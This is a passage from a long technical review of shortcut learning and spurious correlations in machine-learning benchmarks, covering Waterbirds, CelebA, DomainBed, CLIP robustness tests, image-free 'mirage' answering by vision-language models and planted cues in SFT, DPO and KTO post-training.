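The verdict on ImageNet-9 applies to SubpopBench's use of the dataset. SubpopBench's version has no background labels, so the methods treat the nine classes as the groups. Reweighting by class doesn't discourage a network from using the background, and K would probably be near zero however much the network used it. Xiao and colleagues measured that reliance by swapping the backgrounds, and their experiment doesn't depend on whether ImageNet-9 is good for ranking training methods.

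MultiNLI is harder to interpret. Its K is slightly negative, so the reweighted model did a little worse than ERM on the worst group. But in 2019 Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 11 points with group DRO, which was also the best method on the dataset in Bell and colleagues' own runs, at 75.58%. The dataset clearly has a group on which models do poorly, and at least one method improves accuracy on it.

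The most likely explanation is that K uses reweighting as its reference. In the earlier comparisons, reweighting lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI or raised it by only two points. A low K here may show only that reweighting is the wrong remedy. It doesn't show that models ignore negation, and Ravuru and Srivastava's edits indicate that models use it.

Bell and colleagues recomputed K with group DRO instead of reweighting, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.97 across all the datasets and their edited copies. This is reassuring about K in general, but K for a single dataset could still change noticeably. K also compares probabilities instead of accuracies, so a model can classify more of a group correctly and still get a worse K if it is very confident in its remaining errors.

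MultiNLI's failure on convergent validity is doubtful for another reason. Its score depends on comparing a K computed with BERT to Ks computed with ResNet-50, since most of the other benchmarks contain images. Bell and colleagues say such values can't be compared, and partly for this reason they leave both text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, out of a later experiment. CivilComments' pass is doubtful for the same reason. Bell and colleagues also write that their result isn't a criticism of MultiNLI itself, because its creators designed it for something else.

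K can only be as good as the group labels. When Bell and colleagues randomly flipped some attribute labels, K became less able to detect the spurious correlation. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* reports that the group labels in standard benchmarks don't fully capture the spurious correlations in them. A shortcut that nobody has labeled, like the watermark on ImageNet's carton images, might not affect K.

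### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues suggest that someone with a new dataset compute its K, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They tried this on eight datasets, including Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects grouped by world region. They compared it with two simpler policies: always using group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and always using ReSample, which had the best average over the valid ones. ReSample draws training examples equally often from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

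| Dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Best method on the closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% | Waterbirds |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% | Colored MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% | MetaShift |
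| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% | NICO++ |
| Mean | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% | |

Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. But it never beat the better of the two alternatives by more than about a point, and it fell 7.7 points short on MetaShift. Using ReSample on every dataset would have given a slightly higher mean. The MetaShift scores are consistent with a worst group of 65 pictures, in which case the loss there would be only about five pictures per run.

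The closest benchmark was sometimes not very close. For example, MetaShift has a K of 0.18, and the nearest valid benchmark, Colored MNIST, has a K of 0.80. Using the closest benchmark might work better with more benchmarks to choose from, but these results are weak evidence for that approach.

### Accuracy on the line

Another dispute concerns out-of-distribution benchmarks, whose test data come from a different place, time or style than the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed with seven datasets and nine training methods. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), matched or beat the specialized methods on all seven datasets when carefully tuned. It should have done badly on these tests if networks relied heavily on spurious cues.

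A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accuracy on the Line* that a model's accuracy on in-distribution data strongly predicts its accuracy out of distribution. When they plotted one against the other, with the scales stretched near 0% and 100%, the models fell close to a rising straight line. This held for datasets including variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images and wildlife photographs. It also held across network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of images and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides.

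Accuracy can drop sharply even when the line rises. Every model might lose 20 points on photographs from new camera locations and still keep its rank. But the line does seem to rule out a trade-off in which a model gains in-distribution accuracy from a cue and loses accuracy on other data.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found trade-offs between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance in several real datasets. Improving in-distribution accuracy brought smaller and smaller gains out of distribution, and eventually losses. They also point out that many studies select models by in-distribution accuracy, and so discard the models that would reveal any trade-off.

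### When a shift exposes a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that if accuracy under a shift rises steadily with in-distribution accuracy, the shift doesn't test reliance on spurious cues. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) made an earlier version of the argument in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. They say that for a shift to test this reliance, the spurious correlation must reverse in the new data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

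A made-up example shows why a small shift isn't enough. Take several classifiers that recognize birds equally well but rely on the background to different degrees. Suppose that each step up in reliance adds u = 2 points of accuracy on photographs with matching backgrounds and costs v = 8 points on the others. If a share s of the test photographs is mismatched, one step changes overall accuracy by

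$$u(1-s) - v s = 2 - 10s$$

| Test set | Share mismatched | Effect of relying more on the background |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 5% | +1.5 points |
| Small shift | 10% | +1.0 points |
| Break-even | 20% | 0 |
| No correlation | 50% | −3.0 points |
| Correlation reversed | 95% | −7.5 points |

The small shift doubles the share of mismatched photographs, but the classifiers that rely most on the background still score highest. The ranking reverses only when s exceeds u/(u + v), here 20%. A benchmark with s below that point would make using the background look harmless.

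Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if it shows accuracy on the line, meaning that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution also tend to have higher accuracy on the shifted one. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found this pattern in many of the image datasets. The satellite and wildlife datasets where Miller and colleagues found the pattern to be strong would also fail this test, while Camelyon17 is a better candidate. The audit also found harmful spurious correlations in CivilComments, a text dataset. The paper lists the few datasets that pass and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation without anyone designing the change.

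A benchmark's training data matters as much as its test data. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) shows this with Colored MNIST, where standard methods do badly in the environment that reverses the correlation between color and label. Adding another environment with the same reversal brought the worst result much closer to the typical one, because the training data then included evidence that color was unreliable.

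Averaging over the environments can hide such a failure. In the original Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only color averages 60% accuracy across the two training environments and the test set, which looks merely mediocre. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and colleagues warn against averaging across datasets for a similar reason.

The argument is persuasive for small shifts, but a rising line can also appear because models differ in general skill, which raises accuracy everywhere, as well as in how much they rely on a cue. Sagawa and colleagues' three ERM networks for Waterbirds rank in the same order by average and by worst-group accuracy, even though photographs of waterbirds on land expose the shortcut. Three networks are very few, and these also differed in how they were regularized, but they suggest that the choice of models can produce a rising line even when the test is suitable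 for measuring reliance on the cue.

A missing line might result from noise rather than from a shortcut that the shift has exposed. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant inputs, can break the line or even make it slope downward, and proves this for a linear classifier.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a different reason why the two families of benchmarks behave differently. In Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, the spurious signal is simple and varies widely between groups or environments, which suits methods that use group labels. The changes in DomainBed tend to be subtle and spread over many features, so methods have less information to use. On this account, ERM's success on DomainBed may partly reflect how hard it is to do better.

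The same paper found that the size of the training set affects what a test can detect. On its version of Colored MNIST, ERM scored 69% with 500 training images, compared with 82% for a network that saw only gray images. With 2,000 training images, the scores were 90% and 93%, so a comparison of methods on the larger set would have shown little difference between them.

### Failures inside a shifted test set

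In a follow-up paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for shortcuts in benchmarks where models with higher in-distribution accuracy also tend to have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They argue that this pattern can result from pooling very different test examples. Their method, OODSelect, searches a shifted test set for a subset on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, sometimes making up more than half of the test set.

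MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged central chest cavity.

A search for examples that good models get wrong will find some in any test set, because of chance and wrong labels. Chance is less likely to explain all of the examples in subsets this large, and Salaudeen and colleagues report that the examples in each subset share a meaning. A stricter check is to test whether the pattern holds for models that weren't used in the search. Even if it does, a reversed ranking doesn't identify the cue responsible. Identifying it would require editing the suspected cue, as in the background experiments.

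### Label errors

Wrong labels can distort worst-group accuracy much more than average accuracy, because mislabeled images from a large group can make up much of a small one. In CelebA's training set, 66,874 men are labeled "not blond" and 1,387 are labeled "blond". If annotators had mistakenly marked 1% of dark-haired men as blond, about 675 of the 1,387 would be dark-haired, and a classifier that judged hair color perfectly would score only about 51% on that group. At the same error rate for women, only about 3% of the women labeled blond would be dark-haired.

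The real error rate must be lower, at least for mistakes that a network can't predict. Group DRO reached 88.9% on its worst group, so its predictions differ from the labels for at most about 11% of the men labeled "blond", or 20 of the 180 photographs in the test group. If all of those labels were wrong, annotators would have mislabeled roughly 0.2% of dark-haired men. The score alone can't show how many of the mistakes are the network's and how many are the annotators'. Consistent labeling mistakes are harder to notice. If annotators often called light brown hair blond, a network could learn to do the same and be scored as correct.

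Label errors also affect training. Group DRO and reweighting amplify the effect of wrong labels in small groups, and JTT does the same for wrong labels in its error set.

Waterbirds labels each photograph by the bird's species, so putting a species in the wrong category would mislabel every photograph of it. Somewhat under a quarter of the 200 species in the underlying CUB collection are waterbirds, and one landbird species wrongly listed among them would make up about 2% of the waterbirds. Since the test set places half of each kind of bird on each background, this error would lower the best possible score for waterbirds on both backgrounds by about the same amount. It could explain some of the errors that remain after training on balanced data, but not a difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds.

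### The gender attribute in CelebA

CelebA meets all three of Bell and colleagues' technical requirements and has the highest K of any dataset they tested. Their "firm view" is nevertheless that researchers should stop using it for benchmarking. They object that its "male" attribute records how an annotator perceived someone's gender and allows only two values. They argue that building a standard test on this attribute reinforces views of gender that could harm nonbinary and gender-nonconforming people.

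One possible reply is that the classifier does not predict gender. As Bell and colleagues note, it can only output "blond" or "not blond", and researchers use the gender labels to check whether it makes more mistakes on one group of people than another. Auditing a deployed system for unequal treatment requires group labels of some kind, and perceived gender may be the relevant one if the system responds to appearance.

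This reply is stronger for an audit than for a benchmark. A blond-hair detector has no practical use, and researchers who want to compare training methods could use other images. Waterbirds and Citybirds also meet the three requirements, and they involve no people. CelebA does have two advantages over them, since its photographs weren't pasted together and its K is much higher. CheXpert has the same problem as CelebA, because its groups also use patients' recorded gender, along with their race.

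## Tests of large pretrained models

The networks trained on Waterbirds and CelebA each learned their task from a single labeled dataset, so researchers could count how often the spurious attribute matched the label. Many developers now take a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images and give it a new task without further training, which is called zero-shot use.

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which has an image encoder φ_I and a text encoder φ_T. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes an image's list similar to that of its own caption. To classify an image x, a developer writes a description t_c for each class c, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and picks the class whose description is most similar to the image:

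$$f(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \cos\bigl(\phi_I(x),\, \phi_T(t_c)\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge.

Researchers cannot calculate how strongly a cue and a class are correlated in these models' training data, because captions rarely mention backgrounds and nobody has counted the images in each group, such as waterbirds on land. A group that is rare in Waterbirds may be common on the web, or the reverse. They therefore have to infer a model's reliance on a cue from how its answers change when the cue changes.

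*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports the Waterbirds accuracy of a CLIP model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs.

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

A conflicting background lowered accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds, although the model had not been trained on the dataset's skewed groups. The worst-group accuracy of 70.1% also depends on the wording of the descriptions. A wording that made every picture slightly more similar to "waterbird" would raise that score without making the model less sensitive to the background. The difference in accuracy between backgrounds for the same kind of bird is a better measure of how much the model relies on the background.

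### Model size and training data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) compared 194 public models of this type, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The paper measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one labeled shortcut, and on UrbanCars, which has two. The table shows rank correlations across the models, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

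| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | | 0.68 | 0.27 |

ImageNet accuracy is thus a fair guide to the worst group on CelebA and a poor one on UrbanCars. Individual models show how poor:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
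|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP SO400M, 384 pixels | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
| CLIP ViT-H, trained on DFN-5B | 83.4% | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP 2 gopt, 384 pixels | 85.0% | 85.8% | 73.6% |
| CLIP ViT-bigG, trained on MetaCLIP 2 data | 83.0% | 86.0% | 31.2% |

The best zero-shot score on CelebA is about the same as the 88.9% that group DRO reached in 2019 using a group label for every training photograph.

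Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. On average, the larger model's ImageNet accuracy was 2.6 points higher, but its worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results support the claim that size doesn't reliably help, but they are weak evidence that it hurts. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose in 12 of the 26 comparisons, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one, with changes ranging from −48 to +35 points. The standard deviation of these changes is about 24 points, so the average would have a standard error of nearly 5 points even if the comparisons were independent. They aren't, because they come from only 11 sets of models, and a set with three sizes supplies three overlapping comparisons.

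One series of four models, in order of size, scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% on UrbanCars. This variation probably comes from class balance rather than from changes in reliance on the background. Zero-shot classifiers have no training step that sets the balance between two classes, so one model may call far too many cars "urban" and another may not. The choice of descriptions also affects the results. Repeating the test with 80 general-purpose templates raised the correlation between parameters and UrbanCars scores from 0.05 to 0.19.

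They consider the training data a better predictor, and attribute gains of up to 25 points on UrbanCars to careful data selection. That figure is the difference between the average for models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset (78.7%), and the average for CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%). But the models trained on the two datasets also differ in design. Other pairs of similarly sized datasets show little or no difference in their averages. DFN-2B, also filtered, averages 62.8%, against 62.2% for the loosely filtered LAION-2B. The unfiltered pool CommonPool-1B and its filtered counterpart DataComp-1B both average 62.0%, although the filtered one scores higher on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%). These averages also mix model designs, so they don't establish how much filtering helps, but they suggest that 25 points is an extreme case.

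These networks cut an image into square patches before processing it, and the size of the patches had a more consistent effect on UrbanCars. In seven matched pairs, worst-group accuracy averaged 6.8 points lower with 32-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones. On CelebA, the larger patches were slightly better.

### CounterAnimal and the dispute over CLIP

CLIP was known for its robustness on variants of ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that these tests targeted the weaknesses of networks trained on ImageNet and not those of CLIP. They built the CounterAnimal dataset from photographs on iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran one CLIP model and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal,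 the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group. The dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used for selection recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

All 21 CLIP models tested were less accurate on the hard photographs. The model used to select the groups had the largest drop, 30.2 points. This is expected, because choosing the backgrounds on which a model did best and worst also selects for its chance errors. The other 20 models dropped by between 9.4 and 24.2 points, which is better evidence that the backgrounds reduce the accuracy of CLIP models in general.

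Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, because their drops are smaller. The table shows five models of different sizes, all trained on LAION-2B. The last column, calculated from the published scores, divides the error rate on hard photographs by the error rate on easy ones.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
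| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

The drop in accuracy on hard backgrounds nearly halves from the smallest to the largest model, but so does the error rate on easy photographs, so a hard background still roughly doubles the number of mistakes. The larger models are better at recognizing animals, but after accounting for that, there is no evidence in these scores that they depend less on the background.

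The paper's most disputed finding is that networks trained on ImageNet lose less accuracy on CounterAnimal than CLIP models do. The project page, titled *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, called the ImageNet models "more robust than CLIPs" without qualification. But Wang and colleagues chose the photographs because a CLIP model failed on them, and they say they deliberately biased the construction toward CLIP. RoBERTa had the same disadvantage in the rounds of Adversarial NLI that workers wrote against it. The comparison shows that the two kinds of model have different weaknesses, but it doesn't rank them overall.

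Other studies favor CLIP on other tests:

- *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do. The retrained model lost little accuracy and stayed far more robust than ImageNet networks of equal accuracy, so having seen similar pictures can't be the whole explanation.
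- *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared 89 models on images with strong and weak spurious cues. CLIP's advantage shrank considerably when the researchers kept its image encoder but trained a new last layer on ImageNet. Some of the reliance therefore seems to enter with the task training, as it did in the last layer of the Waterbirds networks.
- *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, but much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with writing inside the image.

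Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, question whether CounterAnimal measures reliance on backgrounds at all. Its easy and hard photographs show different animals, often in different poses. The easy flamingos, for example, are in water, and the hard ones are against the sky. To find the cause of each error, they blocked regions of the image inside a CLIP model and measured how much the similarity to the predicted class fell. They attributed an error to the background if the most important regions lay mainly outside the animal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but they attributed only 6.2% and 7.3% of these errors to the background. In most of the others, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

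This probably understates the background's role. A model might classify a polar bear on grass mainly from the bear's features and still label it "brown bear" because of the grass. That error would count as a confusion between similar animals, although a snowy background would have prevented it.

Agarwal and colleagues provide stronger evidence with their own dataset, COVAR. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average compared with the original photographs. Some classes hardly changed and others lost more than 50 points, so an average over many classes can hide a strong dependence on the background in a few of them. Part of the fall may come from the editing itself, since in ImageNet-9 pasting objects onto new backgrounds lowered accuracy even when the backgrounds came from the right class.

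Another approach is to cut out the object before classifying it. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation network to separate the objects in a picture. They reported gains on CounterAnimal, Waterbirds and other datasets, reaching 100% on UrbanCars in some cases. But the program must select which object to classify. One of their methods picks the cutout that gives the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing the answer. They use it to find out how much better object selection could help, so its scores are upper limits on what a deployed system could achieve.

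### SpuriVerse: cases mined from a model's errors

CounterAnimal covers one kind of cue and one task. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for a wider range of cues in models that answer questions about pictures. They didn't choose the cues in advance, but started from mistakes:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks and collected its 11,225 errors.
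2. GPT-4o judged which of these errors a spurious cue could explain and proposed the cue. It accepted 1,717, and human reviewers kept 194 of them.
3. For each of the 194, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. For a question about the weather, both scenes might be sunny, but only one would contain a person with an umbrella.
4. An image generator produced ten pictures of each scene, which people checked.
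5. The researchers kept a case if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue than without it.

This left 124 cases, each with one original picture and ten generated ones that contain the cue. The most common kinds were a visually dominant object that draws attention away from the object in question, and things that usually appear together, such as ski poles and skiing.

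The fifth step is the most valuable because it changes the suspected cue while keeping the answer the same. But it uses only ten pictures per scene. If a model's true accuracy were 50% with and without the cue, chance would produce a 30-point gap in the required direction about 13% of the time. With three independent models, a case with no real effect could pass about a third of the time. So some of the 124 cases may not involve the cue the researchers named.

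The table shows some of the 2025 scores. The ordinary questions are random ones from the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
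| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The best of the 15 models scored 37.9% on the original pictures, which is below chance. A model that couldn't interpret the pictures should score close to chance, so lower scores suggest that something draws the models to the same wrong answers. Wrong labels that the reviewers missed would have the same effect. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, but this is weak evidence of its ability because the set consists of questions it had already got wrong. Its score on the generated pictures is a fairer measure. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may score much higher.

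Asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped two of the three models the researchers tried it on. Warning the models about spurious features and asking them to name these features before answering raised accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. An instruction can't give a model a new ability, so at least some of the errors came from what the models attended to rather than what they could recognize.

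Yang and colleagues then trained two models on 70% of the cases, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%, so every cue in the test was new to the models. They repeated this with five different splits.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen cases | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen cases | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
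| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with the cue | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

They suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring misleading cues, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models had relied on such cues there too. But because the most obvious cue suggests the wrong answer in every training case, the models may simply have learned to reject the obvious answer. That would work on unseen cases of the same kind and fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. BERT learned a similar new shortcut from the passive sentences added to its training set. Pictures in which the cue and the correct answer agree, such as an umbrella in the rain, would help distinguish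 the two explanations.

### Answering without the image

Removing the picture from a visual question works like removing the premise from an inference pair. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, a preprint from March 2026, gave models benchmark questions without their images and without mentioning that anything was missing. The models often described the absent picture in detail and answered from that description, which the researchers call a mirage. They also calculated a mirage score:

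$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}}$$

Across six benchmarks, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. This score isn't corrected for lucky guesses, though, and one of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, where a random guess is right half the time. The table gives accuracies for three multiple-choice benchmarks, two of them medical or biological. The first column of scores is calculated from the published counts of correct answers, and the last shows results on a reduced benchmark.

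| Benchmark | Model | Without the image | With the image | With the image, reduced benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy, 5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine, 5 options) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects, 4 options) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
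| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

If GPT-5.1 knew some answers from the text and guessed evenly on the rest, it would know about 30% of the answers on each benchmark, close to the 31% that the same calculation gives for hypotheses in MultiNLI. The paper states that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every case. However, according to the counts for Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was larger on MicroVQA (36.7 points, compared with 32.1% accuracy without images) and on MedXpertQA-MM.

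The preprint's closest counterpart to a hypothesis-only classifier is a small language model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outperformed the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its base model came out before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the questions from the web. The wording of the questions and answer options must therefore reveal a great deal about the correct answers.

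Some of this knowledge is legitimate. A medical question may give the patient's age and symptoms, and a doctor could often narrow down the diagnosis from those. The benchmark then fails as a test of vision, but the model hasn't necessarily used a spurious cue. Contamination is also possible. Naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that it had learned the benchmark's typical patterns or particular questions.

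GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that models use more hidden patterns when they behave as if an image were present. The altered instructions might instead have led the model to put less effort into the answer. Either way, tests that ask a model to guess may underestimate how well it can answer from the text alone.

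To repair the benchmarks, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. Only 23% to 26% of the questions remained. Lucky guesses account for part of this loss. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions even if the text revealed nothing. The remaining questions are harder than average, or their wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 falls below the guessing rate of 20% on MicroVQA. As with the "hard" pairs in SNLI, these scores don't measure what a model can do with an image alone. Asadi and colleagues say the scores are only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

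*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) tested five commercial models on questions from ten domains. At least one model answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image, and adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on the domain. The paper argues that ordinary training does little to discourage models from ignoring the image, because where the question largely determines the answer, a model that ignores the image has almost as low a loss as one that uses it.

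A model that answers correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, and uses the similarity between its answers with and without the image as a proxy. But the two answers can also agree because the image and the text both support them. Replacing the image with one that calls for a different answer would be a more direct test.

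### Prompted language models

Contamination is an even greater problem for testing language models on natural language inference. SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS have been public since 2015, 2017 and 2019, so a model trained on web text may have seen their sentences and labels. It could then score well on HANS by remembering the examples instead of analyzing their grammar. Similarly, a model that predicts SNLI labels well from the hypotheses alone may have learned the annotation artifacts or may remember the pairs.

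New sentences made from HANS's templates would rule out memory of particular pairs, though not of the templates. Researchers could compare a model's scores on the original hypotheses and on rewritten ones that keep the artifact, such as "never", but change the other words. The score should drop if the model remembers the pairs and stay about the same if it uses the artifact. Researchers could also check whether naming the dataset raises the score, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro.

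### Spurious cues in post-training

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting a cue themselves. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, which compares three methods of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a general language model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked good or bad.

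The researchers planted a pattern in each of nine training sets and made two versions of each set, with the pattern in 10% or 90% of the examples. In one set, only the good answers contained a date. They trained three Llama 3 models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on every version with every method, and tested them on questions without the restriction. The table shows the three models' average accuracy with the pattern in 10% and then 90% of the examples.

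| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: good answers contain certain words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Arithmetic: all correct results lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a text: good answers contain certain words | 46.6% → 46.9% | 30.5% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 30.6% |
| Questions about a text: good answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
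| Questions about a text: answer found late in the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
| Questions about a text: the good answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Instructions: good answers use only three words | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

On the other two instruction tasks, most models scored close to zero at both levels, so those results cannot be used to judge the effect of the cue. Either the models lacked the ability to do the tasks or the test was too strict for them.

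Superfluous words and dates did almost no harm, even at 90%. Patterns that changed which answers the model learned to give caused the serious losses. Models trained with SFT mostly on examples labeled "no answer" lost more than three quarters of their accuracy.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are more robust in arithmetic and that SFT is better for questions about a text. The first claim rests mainly on how accurate the models were, since SFT didn't get worse in arithmetic as the pattern became more common. The training settings may also explain DPO's stability. SFT used a learning rate almost seven times as high as DPO's and went through the data three times instead of once, so it probably changed the models much more. DPO's accuracy on questions about a text stayed between 30.1% and 31.1% in seven of the eight conditions, as if the training had hardly affected it. If DPO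 taught the models little, they would also have learned little from the cues in the data. Distinguishing this from real robustness would require the models' scores before post-training and a comparison in which each method had taught the intended task equally well.
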